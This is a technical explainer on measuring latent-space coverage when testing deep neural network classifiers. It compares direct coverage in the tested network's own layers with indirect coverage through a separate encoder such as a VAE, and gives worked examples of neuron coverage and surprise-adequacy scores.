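# Direct and indirect latent-space coverage in testing deep learning systems

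## What latent-space coverage measures

Latent-space coverage measures how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers tuned on example data during training. It turns each input into intermediate lists of numbers before it gives an output, and the space these lists lie in is its latent space. To measure coverage, a tester divides this space into parts and counts how many the test inputs reach. The idea comes from ordinary software engineering, where coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run.

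### From image to latent vector

A network receives an image as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant together, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

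*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) includes a toy network small enough to calculate by hand. Its input is a pair of numbers. For the input (0, 1), the three neurons in the next layer compute weighted sums of 1, −2 and 1. ReLU changes the −2 to 0, so the layer outputs (1, 0, 1). The following layer uses its own weights to get 3, −2 and 8, and outputs (3, 0, 8) after ReLU. Real image classifiers do the same kind of arithmetic with many more neurons.

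A layer of three neurons might output (1, 0, 1) for an input. This list is a latent vector, and its numbers are the coordinates of the point to which the network maps that input in the layer's three-dimensional latent space. A layer of 500 neurons has a 500-dimensional latent space, in which distances are calculated the same way.

Later layers hold more abstract information than early ones. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. Its first layers pick out edges and colours, and its last layers assemble these into noses, eyes, wheels and headlights. Two photographs of the same stop sign taken a step apart differ in almost every pixel, but the network has to give both the same answer, so training tends to bring them close together in the late layers. Pei and colleagues also counted active neurons in a 268-neuron classifier of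 handwritten digits, where a typical image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits.

Distance in latent space is only a rough guide to similarity, and long distances are less reliable than short ones. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) found that vision networks capture the similarity between breeds of dog fairly well, but the relations between broad categories much less well. In one common image model, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits because they shared a texture, colour or background. When picking the odd one out of three images from broadly different categories, standard models matched the majority human choice 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

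Human judgements of similarity also change with context, while an input's position in latent space is fixed. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. When shown these with a picture of a deer, people chose the canoe as the odd one out. A model that ignored the deer chose the dog, since the other two are vehicles. A tester who treats two inputs as the same kind because their latent vectors are close is therefore making an assumption that can be wrong for the task at hand.

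### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually check a trained network by measuring its accuracy, the share of held-out examples it gets right. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) observe in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that machine-learning researchers often use "testing" to mean little more than this measurement, while software testers also look for faults and for problems with robustness or reliability.

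A valid input is one that could occur in the intended use and has a correct answer. A square of random pixels, for example, is not a valid input to a traffic-sign classifier. A failure is a wrong output on a valid input, and a fault is a defect in the network or its training that causes a group of failures. If a sign classifier's training images include no signs at night, that gap is a fault, and each night-time sign the network misclassifies because of it is a failure. Marijan and Gotlieb stress that the defect in a learned system can lie in the training data even when the code is correct.

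Suppose a test suite, the set of inputs used to test a network, contains 1,000 photographs of signs, all taken in daylight. If the network identifies 990 of them correctly, its accuracy is 99%, but the tester has learned nothing about how it performs at night. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) argue in *DeepGauge* that a score based only on outputs depends heavily on how representative the test data are. Randomly splitting one collection of images into training and test sets does not help much, because both sets will lack whatever the collection lacks. Failures of this sort are easy to produce. When Pei and colleagues slightly darkened a road image on which a driving network had correctly steered left, the network steered right, towards the guardrail.

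Programmers had the same worry about hand-written code long before neural networks mattered, and they used coverage to address it. Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes that they trigger, so an "if" is fully covered only when tests have made its condition both true and false. If a line runs only when a speed reading exceeds 200 and no test goes above 150, the tests cannot reveal a bug in that line, and statement coverage is below 100%. Ma and colleagues cite a European space-software standard that requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality.

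Coverage is a proxy for how well tests find faults, since a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, note that researchers have long disputed how well code coverage tracks fault-finding ability, and that industry uses it anyway because it is simple to compute and takes few resources.

Code coverage does not work as a measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. As Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz*, a network's code is mostly a sequence of matrix multiplications, so it runs the same lines whatever the picture shows, and only the numbers it computes change. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks and reached 100% code coverage every time.

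### From counting neurons to mapping vectors

Pei and colleagues proposed to count neurons in place of lines. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input. For a test suite $T$ and a set of neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

$$\frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

In a small example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, giving a neuron coverage of 0.625. On fifteen real networks, the ten inputs that executed all the code never covered more than 34% of the neurons, so neuron coverage could still increase after code coverage had reached 100%.

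A yes-or-no count per neuron discards much of the information in the neuron's output. DeepGauge (Ma et al., 2018) uses a finer count. It records the lowest and highest output of each neuron over the training data, divides that range into $k$ equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach, across all neurons. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 8 in training and $k$ is 4, each section is 2 wide, and tests that produce outputs of 1.3, 1.9 and 6.5 reach two of the four. DeepGauge also has separate counts for outputs outside the training range, where Ma and colleagues expected the rarer kinds of misbehaviour.

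Critics soon objected that high neuron coverage was too easy to reach. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result in which 25 random images of handwritten digits brought a digit classifier close to 100% coverage. The digit classifiers tested by Pei and colleagues, however, reached only 58% to 84% on a full test set of 10,000 images. The threshold probably explains much of the gap, and this sensitivity to one setting makes neuron coverage hard to use as a standard. Pei and colleagues set the threshold at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Odena and Goodfellow describe a version in which any output above zero counts.

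A deeper problem is that neuron coverage treats each neuron separately, as do DeepGauge's sections, so neither measures combinations of activations. DeepXplore gives the hypothetical example of a network that mistakes a clown for a car because the neurons for "nose" and "red" are both strongly active, a pairing that random tests would seldom include. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red one, so those two pictures already cover both neurons, and adding the clown doesn't increase neuron coverage. Detecting the combination requires looking at the latent vector as a whole.

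Two 2018 works measured coverage using the whole vector of neuron outputs. Odena and Goodfellow stored this vector for each test and counted a new input as new coverage only if its vector was more than a set distance from every stored one. Kim, Feldt and Yoo, in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compared each test's vector with those of the training data and gave the input a "surprise" score that rises as it becomes less familiar. They also saw a difficulty that code coverage does not have, because a program has a finite number of lines but an input can be arbitrarily surprising. Past some point an input is irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier, so someone has to decide how much surprise is worth covering.

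Byun and Rayadurgam took the vectors from a different model altogether, a variational autoencoder or VAE. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, trace the method to two papers of 2014, one of them their own. A VAE consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short latent vector, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that vector. Strictly, the encoder gives a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and for measuring coverage Byun and Rayadurgam keep only the means. Training minimises, over the images $x$, the sum

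$$-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q(z|x)}[\log P(x|z)] + \mathrm{KL}[Q(z|x)\,\|\,P(z)].$$

The left-hand term is large when the decoder reconstructs the image poorly from the latent vector $z$. The right-hand term is large when the encoder's distribution $Q$ differs greatly from a pre-chosen distribution $P$, usually a bell curve centred on zero in every coordinate. Together, the two terms produce a compact space in which similar images lie near one another. The overall shape of this space is roughly known, which makes it easy to divide into regions.

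In their experiment, Byun and Rayadurgam trained a VAE with eight latent coordinates on handwritten digits and cut each coordinate into three sections, for 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. They then compared test suites containing only one digit, such as all the fours, with a suite containing all ten:

| Measure | Suites of a single digit | Suite of all ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 73.3–73.4% | 73.5% |
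| Coverage of VAE combinations | 14.1–29.9% | 83.6% |

A test suite containing only fours looked as thorough by neuron coverage as one containing every digit, but latent-space coverage clearly distinguished the two. The experiment was small, and Byun and Rayadurgam call the choice of eight coordinates and three sections arbitrary. It also examined only variety, and a more varied suite does not necessarily find more failures.

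Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, cite research in which neuron coverage showed little correlation with the quality of a test suite, and they propose a measure based on the outputs of whole layers instead. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers and found a dip in publications in 2021, which they link to such doubts about neuron coverage, and a recovery from 2022 on. Work on latent spaces has continued, but not all of it favours coverage as a goal. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises one coverage-driven method for spreading its tests over so many combinations that few are left for the regions where the network is uncertain.

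### Direct and indirect coverage, and a worked example

Direct coverage is the share of a defined set of targets that a test suite reaches in the latent space of the network being tested. Indirect coverage is the same measure taken in the latent space of a separate model that encodes the same inputs. *Input Distribution Coverage*, by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, uses a VAE as the separate model. The choice between direct and indirect coverage depends on what the tester can access and wants to learn.

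The counting is the same either way. Take a traffic-sign classifier and a latent space with just two coordinates. Cut each coordinate into four intervals, and the space falls into 4 × 4 = 16 cells. Run the test suite, find the latent vector of each image, and mark the cell in which it lands:

| | Coordinate 1, interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 | Interval 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordinate 2, interval 4** | reached | reached | empty | empty |
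| **Interval 3** | reached | reached | reached | empty |
| **Interval 2** | reached | reached | reached | empty |
| **Interval 1** | reached | reached | empty | empty |

The tests reach 10 of the 16 cells, so coverage is 62.5%. The map is more useful than the percentage because it also shows where the gaps are. In this case, no test image has a first coordinate in the top interval. Training doesn't specify which feature each coordinate represents, so that interval might correspond to glare, large signs, or some mixture with no name.

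The 62.5% figure does not show whether the outputs were right. A classifier that misclassified every sign in the suite could have the same coverage as one that classified them all correctly. One image is also enough to mark a cell as covered, so a suite of 1,000 images with 991 in a single cell and one in each of nine others would also score 62.5%.

The figure also doesn't show whether the six empty cells can occur in use. If four of them correspond to pictures that no camera on a road would ever take, the suite has reached 10 of the 12 cells that matter, or 83%, and two gaps remain. If all six can occur, nobody has tried the classifier on six kinds of ordinary input. Telling these cases apart takes knowledge of the operating domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work.

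## Choosing between direct and indirect coverage

Before counting cells, a tester has to choose between the tested network's own latent space and a separate model's. Coverage measured in either space misses some failures, and the two tend to miss different ones.

### What the two terms mean

Let $\varphi$ be a function that turns an input into a latent vector, and let $C$ be the set of cells that the tests should reach. The coverage of a test suite $T$ is

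$$\mathrm{cov}_\varphi(T)=\frac{|\{c\in C:\varphi(x)\in c\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|C|}.$$

The tested network's output can be written as $f(x)=h(g(x))$, where $g$ is everything up to a chosen layer and $h$ is everything after it. Coverage is direct if $\varphi=g$. It is indirect if $\varphi$ is the encoder of a separate model, whose vectors play no part in computing $f(x)$. The distinction does not depend on who trained $\varphi$. For example, many classifiers add a small final layer to a large general-purpose image model, and the vectors from that model give direct coverage of the classifier.

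The words "direct" and "indirect" have no settled meaning in this field. Researchers more often distinguish white-box methods, which use a network's internals, from black-box methods, which do not. Guo and colleagues add a gray-box category for measures that need some internal information, such as neuron outputs, but not weights or gradients. Gray-box measures make up 73.4% of the coverage measures in their survey, compared with 13.9% for white-box and 12.7% for black-box measures. Direct latent-space coverage is usually gray-box. Indirect coverage is black-box, but so are measures that use only the network's outputs, so the two sets of terms don't match exactly.

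In ordinary software testing, "direct" and "indirect" coverage have a different meaning. Huo and Clause, in *Interpreting Coverage Information Using Direct and Indirect Coverage*, call a statement directly covered if a test itself calls the method (a named block of code) that contains it, and indirectly covered if the tests reach it only through other methods. In their example, one method divides 2 by a number $b$, and the tests reach it only through a second method that always sets $b$ to 2. The tests execute every statement in the program but cannot trigger the division by zero that occurs when $b$ is 0.

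Huo and Clause measured 17 Java applications and found that between 9.4% and 59.5% of the covered statements were covered only indirectly. They then planted small artificial faults, known as mutants, and checked how many the existing tests caught, which their tool could do for 12 of the applications. In all 12, the tests caught a larger share of the mutants in directly covered code than in indirectly covered code, by 5.1 to 41.7 percentage points. In the charting library JFreeChart, they caught 55.0% of the former and 29.2% of the latter. This is good evidence about how tests should call a program. But it gives no reason to expect direct latent-space coverage to beat indirect latent-space coverage, because both of Huo and Clause's categories refer to code in the same program and no separate model is involved.

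"Direct" could also mean counting the occupied part of a latent space, and "indirect" inferring its size from a proxy score. DataEval, a library for checking datasets, reports both kinds of measure. It gives the share of each class's images that lie in thinly sampled parts of the space, and the class's dispersion, which is based on the average distance of its latent vectors from their centre. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) proposes dispersion as a measure of test data quality.

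A score that stands in for coverage, such as average distance from the centre, can rank test suites wrongly. Suppose a latent coordinate runs from 0 to 10 and is divided into ten equal intervals. A suite with one test in the middle of each interval covers all of them, and its average distance from the centre is 2.5. A suite with half its tests at 0.5 and half at 9.5 has a higher average distance, 4.5, but covers only 20% of the intervals. This can happen in either kind of latent space, so the distinction between counts and stand-in scores is separate from the choice of space.

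### Failures that direct coverage hides

The later layers of a network can use only the information that reaches them. Suppose that two valid inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same latent vector, so that $g(x_1)=g(x_2)$. The later layers then receive identical numbers, and

$$f(x_1)=h(g(x_1))=h(g(x_2))=f(x_2).$$

If the two inputs have different correct answers, the network must get at least one of them wrong. But both inputs fall in the same cell, so adding the second to a suite that already contains the first doesn't change coverage.

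Suppose a photograph of a 30 km/h sign and one of an 80 km/h sign both have glare on the first digit. A person can still tell the 3 from the 8, but the network's early layers map both photographs to the same point, (2.1, 0.4), and the network classifies both as 80. If the suite already contains the 80 sign, the network passes that test and the cell containing that point counts as covered. A tester who looks only for empty cells then has no reason to photograph the 30 sign, and on the road the network will give the car a limit of 80 in a 30 zone.

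Networks easily lose differences like this. With ReLU, a neuron whose weighted sum is −2 for one photograph and −5 for the other outputs zero for both. Some of this loss is desirable, because a classifier should treat two photographs of the same 30 sign alike. The cell count doesn't use the correct answers, so it doesn't show whether a loss is useful or harmful.

Dividing the space into smaller cells cannot separate identical vectors. It can help when the vectors are close but different, since a wide cell may straddle the decision boundary, the surface in latent space where the network's answer changes. An earlier layer may also retain a difference that a later one loses. The argument assumes that all the information passes through the chosen layer, but some networks have shortcuts that carry numbers around a layer. The argument also applies to anything computed from $g(x)$, such as a two-dimensional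 map of the layer or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a latent vector as a longer, mostly zero vector.

Ordinary code has a similar problem. According to Huo and Clause, Voas and Miller assumed that a function is more likely to contain undetected failures if it gives the same output for many different inputs. A function that checks whether a whole number is odd is one example.

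The problem is worse when coverage is used to decide which tests to keep. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, built test suites by going through a large pool of images in random order and keeping an image only if it increased coverage. With direct coverage, that rule would discard the 30 sign whenever the 80 sign came first. Byun and colleagues also point out that tests based on a program's structure can miss functionality that the programmer never wrote. A network that never learned to read digits through glare has the same kind of omission, and the omission does not show up as an empty cell.

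Invalid tests can also increase coverage measured inside the tested network. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) compared valid and invalid tests across eight networks, three test generators and four neuron-based coverage measures. In 72% of the comparisons, the invalid tests reached at least as much coverage as the valid ones. None of the four measures counted cells in a whole latent space, but the definition of direct coverage does not exclude invalid inputs either.

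### Failures that indirect coverage hides

A separate model can expose the glare failure if its encoder places the two signs in different cells. The tester would then see that the suite misses one of those cells and would look for a photograph to cover it. But the encoder is not guaranteed to separate the signs. The tested network $f$ works from the original images, so $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ can differ even when the encoder $e$ gives $e(x_1)=e(x_2)$. Inputs on opposite sides of the tested network's decision boundary can therefore share a cell in the separate model, and a single test will mark that cell as covered.

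A VAE could easily merge the two signs, since it is trained to reconstruct the whole image. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 might take up 10 of the 1,024 pixels. Getting them wrong adds little to the reconstruction error compared with getting the sky wrong, which adds a lot. With only a few coordinates, the VAE may therefore represent the digit badly even if it represents the sky well.

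A VAE can also separate inputs that the classifier treats alike, which wastes testing effort. If the classifier ignores the background, photographs of one sign against sky, trees and a brick wall may fill three cells of the VAE's latent space while exercising the classifier in only one way. These tests have some value because they check that the classifier ignores the background, but they increase coverage as much as three tests of different signs would.

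Well-known general-purpose models disagree about which images are alike. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, while models of the DINO family learned from images alone. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) searched a large image collection for pairs that either model rated above 0.8 in similarity and the other rated below 0.5. CLIP tended to group images by the type of object or by text visible in the picture, even when the style differed. DINO put more weight on visual resemblance. CLIP's sensitivity to text might be an advantage for a sign classifier, but a tester would have to check this on actual signs.

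The differences also appear within narrow categories. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) found that DINOv2 grouped pictures of dogs mainly by breed, while CLIP grouped them by the animals' gestures. A test suite with every breed in the same pose could therefore look varied in DINOv2 and repetitive in CLIP. *KODA* (2026) found that the disagreements between the two models were concentrated in the relations between particular breeds, so they are unlikely to cancel out as random noise would.

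The choice of separate model may affect absolute numbers more than it affects comparisons between sets of images. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used CLIP and DINOv3 to judge methods of adding adverse conditions to images. The two models ranked the methods consistently, although the distances were smaller in CLIP. If coverage behaves similarly, a finding that suite A covers more than suite B would be more reliable than a finding that suite A covers 70%. That experiment measured realism, so a tester can check whether a coverage ranking holds by repeating the count in a second model.

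### Comparisons of the two kinds of latent space

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, compared a network's own latent space with those of two separate models. They were looking for groups of failures and did not measure coverage, but both tasks depend on whether the latent space separates the relevant inputs.

In one experiment, a network was trained to sort photographs of faces into "old" and "young" using deliberately unbalanced data. The training set had 24,812 old men and as many young women, but only 6,203 old women and 6,203 young men. The network came to rely on gender. It was right about 90% of the time on old men and 92% on young women, but only 54% on old women and 57% on young men.

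Jain and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier for each of the two age classes, using latent vectors from held-out images, to predict whether the network would classify an image correctly. With CLIP's vectors, 89% of the images flagged as likely failures showed old women or young men, although these groups made up only 33% of the images. Vectors from Inception, an image classifier trained on a different collection of photographs, worked only slightly worse.

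When the linear classifier used the network's own penultimate layer, its predictions closely followed the network's reported confidence, so a tester could have learned much the same by sorting the images by confidence. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the layer's close ties to the training data. The network could have memorised the few old women it saw in training, and their latent vectors would then differ from those of old women it had never seen. The network had fitted its training data perfectly, so the linear classifier predicted that it would classify every training image correctly, including those from the two difficult groups.

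The geometry of the last layers also helps to explain the result. In a typical classifier, the output layer computes a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's numbers for each class, and these sums determine the confidence. A linear classifier trained on the same numbers also computes a weighted sum, so it can come close to reproducing the confidence. This problem only partly affects coverage, because counting cells involves no such classifier. But coverage still depends on the same vectors, so if memorised and new images of old women lie far apart, we can infer little about one group's coverage from the other's.

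Later work doesn't show a general advantage for separate models. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, introduced PlaneSpot, which reduces the tested network's own penultimate layer to two dimensions and looks for clusters of failures there. They trained networks to recognise squares in synthetic images and mislabelled chosen kinds of image, so they knew where each network would fail. PlaneSpot was competitive with earlier methods, including Domino, which uses a separate model (CLIP), and often beat them. The general trends also held on real photographs.

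The set-up may have favoured the network's own layer. Mislabelling trains a network to react differently to the chosen images, so its later layers have to separate them from correctly labelled ones. In the glare example, by contrast, the network fails because it does not separate the images at all.

PlaneSpot and Domino also differ in more than their latent spaces. According to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), PlaneSpot adds the network's confidence to each vector before clustering, while Domino uses the network's predictions and the correct labels. The choice of method can matter a great deal even when the latent space is the same. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) supplied CLIP vectors to several failure-finding methods. When a network failed on a rare kind of image, 61.1% of the best method's top ten images were of that kind,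 compared with 18.1% for PlaneSpot.

Byun and colleagues compared an indirect measure, which uses a VAE as the separate model, with surprise coverage, a direct measure based on how far each test lies from the training data. On three classifiers of handwritten digits, 15% to 27% of the tests selected for surprise coverage revealed failures. VAE coverage did worse than random selection, with 7% to 8% of tests revealing failures compared with 11% to 12%.

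The VAE did much better on three networks that predict steering angles from road images. In the suites it selected, 31% to 65% of the tests revealed failures, compared with 16% to 17% in randomly selected suites. Byun and colleagues partly attribute this to the road images, which came from different conditions than the training data and so gave an advantage to measures that favor novel inputs. The surprise measure they used depends on classes and does not apply to steering angles, so the road results compare the VAE only with random selection and neuron-based measures. The results give little reason to expect that either kind of coverage will always find more failures.

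### What each choice costs

Direct coverage requires the output of at least one layer for every test. A developer can record these outputs easily, but a customer who uses a network through a remote interface usually cannot. Guo and colleagues note that this restriction is common for systems built on large pre-trained models. Indirect coverage needs only the test inputs and an encoder, so a tester can measure it before the network under test exists.

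Retraining affects direct and indirect coverage very differently. Byun (2022), in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, points out that retraining can change a network completely and invalidate any earlier coverage analysis. Rerunning the tests to get new latent vectors usually takes little compute, so the greater loss is the work of interpreting the gaps. A tester may take a week to establish that an empty interval corresponds to glare, and after retraining the same interval may correspond to something else or to nothing recognisable. Developers can train and evaluate a network hundreds of times while tuning it, so a detailed direct analysis makes most sense near the end of tuning.

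Retraining a network does not change its indirect coverage as long as the encoder and the tests stay the same. This makes indirect coverage useful for managing a test collection, but it cannot be used to detect changes in the network, even if retraining makes the sign classifier much worse at night.

Computing resources are a weaker argument against direct coverage than they may seem. Storing the latent vector of a single 500-neuron layer takes about 2 kilobytes per test at four bytes per number, or 20 megabytes for 10,000 tests. Byun and colleagues calculate a much larger figure for measures that track a very large number of neurons separately. Storing one bit for each of 100 million items takes 11.9 megabytes per test, or about 119 gigabytes for 10,000 tests. Indirect coverage also takes computation, because it requires a separate model. In the experiments by Byun and colleagues, the VAEs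 had 13 to 38 million parameters (the numbers tuned in training), while every tested network had fewer than one million. Indirect coverage saves computation when the VAE is trained once and used for many networks.

The results of direct coverage can depend on which layer is measured, and those of indirect coverage on the separate model and its training data. For the neuron-based measures, Byun and colleagues used the last few layers of their larger networks, reasoning that these hold higher-level features, and said that the effect of this choice needed further study. *TEASMA* (2023) notes that a VAE's latent vectors are usable only for inputs that follow the same distribution as its training data. It also notes that no method exists for accurately matching input features to regions of the latent space, so an empty cell in a VAE's latent space has no reliable description either.

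If the VAE is trained on the tested network's own training data, indirect coverage also depends on what those data contain. If they include no signs at night, the VAE's latent space is unlikely to have a region for them, and the suite could reach 100% indirect coverage without a single night-time image. A model trained on a broader collection might represent night-time signs properly, but it could also fail to capture details that matter only for reading signs.

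### Matching the choice to the purpose

The two measures are most useful together when they disagree. Suppose ten photographs fall in one cell of the tested network but in five cells of a separate model. The tester should check their correct labels. If some show a 30 sign and others an 80 sign, the network may be confusing them, and the tester should collect more images of that kind. Photographs that share a cell in the separate model but lie far apart in the tested network are also worth checking, because the network may be separating them by a detail that matters, such as a digit, or by one that should not matter, such as a watermark.

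This comparison only works for images that the tester already has. If neither latent space separates the two signs, neither coverage figure will show the gap, and the tester can find it only by knowing the operating domain. Averaging the two percentages makes no sense because they are calculated over different cells. A report should give each percentage separately and state the layer, the separate model and its training data, and how the tester divided each space.

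| Purpose | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan which data to collect before the network is final | Indirect | The cells stay the same when developers retrain the network |
| Test a network available only through a remote interface | Indirect | The tester needs no access to its layers |
| Use one test suite for several candidate networks | Indirect | All the candidates share one set of cells |
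| Check which internal states of the finished network the tests reach | Direct | The vectors come from the network that will go into use |
| Check whether retraining has changed how the network represents the tests | Direct | An indirect figure cannot change unless the tests or the encoder do |
| Test inputs unlike the separate model's training data | Direct, with a separate check that the inputs are valid | The encoder's vectors may be unreliable for such inputs |
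| Look for inputs that the network wrongly treats alike | Both | Such inputs may share a direct cell and fall in different indirect ones |
| Support a decision to release the network | Both, reported separately | Either space may expose a gap that the other hides |

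## Measuring direct coverage in the tested network

A tester who has chosen direct coverage can measure it in five steps:

1. Choose a layer of the tested network.
2. Run the training data and the test suite through the network, and record that layer's latent vector for every input.
3. Choose a measure and fix its settings.
4. Compute the measure for the test suite.
5. Repeat with other layers and settings, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

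The grid of cells from the traffic-sign example is the most obvious measure, but it is impractical for a layer of realistic size. With 500 neurons and only two intervals per neuron, the grid has 2⁵⁰⁰ cells, a number with 151 digits, and no test suite could reach a noticeable share of them. The measures below avoid this problem by reducing each latent vector, or the whole collection of vectors, to a single number, and each loses different information as a result.

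### Choosing a layer and recording its vectors

Studies often measure direct coverage in the last layer before the network's decision. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* and *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), a comparison of settings for automated test generation, both use the final fully connected layer, which has one neuron per class. Latent vectors in that layer are short, with ten numbers for a digit classifier and 43 for a classifier of 43 types of traffic sign. The argument for using this layer is that it summarises everything the network uses to decide, but it is also where the network has discarded the most information.

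The evidence does not favour measuring at any one depth. In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested how well surprise scores from each layer separated ordinary test images from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network fail. On their scale, 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. In a classifier of small colour photographs, one type of surprise score reached 93% on one type of attack when computed from an early layer, but only 59% from the deepest. On another type of attack, its result rose from 63% at the first layer to almost 100% at the deepest. In a digit classifier, the last hidden layer reached only 38% on a third type of attack, while every earlier layer exceeded 99%.

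Combining all the layers does not solve the problem. A different surprise score detected one attack at 72% when computed from all neurons in the photograph classifier, compared with 90% when computed from the deepest layer alone.

Recording the vectors is simple when the network gives one answer per image, but some networks give many. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) studied a Hyundai network that labels every pixel of a road image as lane, vehicle, road and so on. The network's latent vectors form a 64 by 42 grid, while its output has 512 by 336 pixels. They enlarged the grid to the output size so that each labelled pixel had its own latent vector, which gives 172,032 vectors per image.

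Recurrent networks process a sequence by passing it through the same layer repeatedly. Guo and colleagues point out that such a layer does not keep the same latent space from one input sequence to another, so a tester can't compare its vectors in the same way as those from an image classifier.

### Three ways to score surprise

A surprise score measures how unfamiliar an input's latent vector is compared with the vectors of the training data. For a classifier, testers usually compare the input only with training inputs that the network puts in the same class. A photograph might be ordinary among all the training images but still be a very odd example of the class the network chose. Because the comparison uses the network's own predictions, testers can compute surprise without knowing the correct answers.

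As before, let $g(x)$ be the latent vector of input $x$ in the chosen layer. Let $c$ be the class that the network assigns to $x$, and let $D_c$ be the set of training inputs that the network also assigns to $c$.

**Likelihood-based surprise** estimates how densely the training vectors lie around $g(x)$. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve $K_H$ on every training vector and averages their heights at the new point:

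$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x_i\in D_c}K_H\big(g(x)-g(x_i)\big),\qquad \text{surprise}(x)=-\log \hat f(x).$$

Suppose a layer has one neuron, two training inputs give outputs of 0 and 2, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. A test with output 1 lies between them, where the density is about 0.24, so its surprise is 1.4. A test with output 5 has a density of about 0.002 and a surprise of 6.1.

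The tester must set the width of the bell curves, $H$, usually with a standard formula. Yuan and colleagues got infinite values in their calculations and suspected that these explained why a set of adversarial examples had zero likelihood-based coverage. Kim and colleagues could not compute this score over all neurons at once, and within a layer they dropped neurons whose output barely varied over the training data. This saves time, but a tester would want to know about a neuron that stays inactive on the training data and responds to night-time signs.

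**Distance-based surprise** is a ratio of two distances. Find the training vector nearest to $g(x)$ among those of the same predicted class, and call that training input $x_a$. Then, starting from $x_a$, find the nearest training vector of any other class, and call that input $x_b$. The score is

$$\text{surprise}(x)=\frac{\|g(x)-g(x_a)\|}{\|g(x_a)-g(x_b)\|}.$$

If a new photograph lies at a distance of 2 from the nearest training image of its class, and that training image lies at a distance of 4 from the nearest image of another class, the surprise is 2/4 = 0.5. Dividing by the second distance makes a distance of 2 count for more when the next class is 3 away than when it is 30 away. Because the score depends on the distance to another class, it only works for classifiers.

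**Mahalanobis surprise** replaces the individual training vectors with a summary of each class. Kim and colleagues introduced it for the Hyundai network in 2020 because likelihood-based surprise became too slow on large training sets. It needs only the mean $\mu_c$ of the class's training vectors and their covariance matrix $S_c$, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together:

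$$\text{surprise}(x)=\sqrt{(g(x)-\mu_c)^\top S_c^{-1}(g(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. For example, suppose a class is centred on (0, 0) and its two coordinates have variances 4 and 1 and no covariance. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are at the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but their surprise scores are 2 and 4. Vekariya and colleagues use the same formula without the square root, which would make these scores 4 and 16, so a bucket limit that suits one version does not suit the other.

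Likelihood-based and distance-based surprise take longer to compute as the training set grows, because both compare each test with individual training vectors. Mahalanobis surprise compares each test only with a precomputed class summary, so its time per test does not grow with the training set. With 10,000 tests and 60,000 training images, a straightforward implementation of distance-based surprise computes about 600 million distances. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, rewrote the program and cut the time for a digit dataset of this size from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds on a laptop. They also found that using a third of the training data detected adversarial digits almost as well.

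Larger datasets are still a problem. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images, Yuan and colleagues needed more than 12 hours to compute distance-based surprise for one test suite. They couldn't use Mahalanobis surprise on ImageNet at all, because it stores a separate matrix for each of the 1,000 classes. A matrix covering all 27,560 neurons of one of their classifiers would have about 760 million entries, while one covering a single layer of 500 neurons would have a manageable 250,000.

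### From surprise scores to surprise coverage

Surprise describes one input. To get a figure for a whole test suite, Kim and colleagues choose an upper bound $U$, cut the range from 0 to $U$ into $n$ equal buckets, and count the buckets that contain at least one test:

$$\text{surprise coverage}(T)=\frac{\text{number of buckets that tests in } T \text{ reach}}{n}.$$

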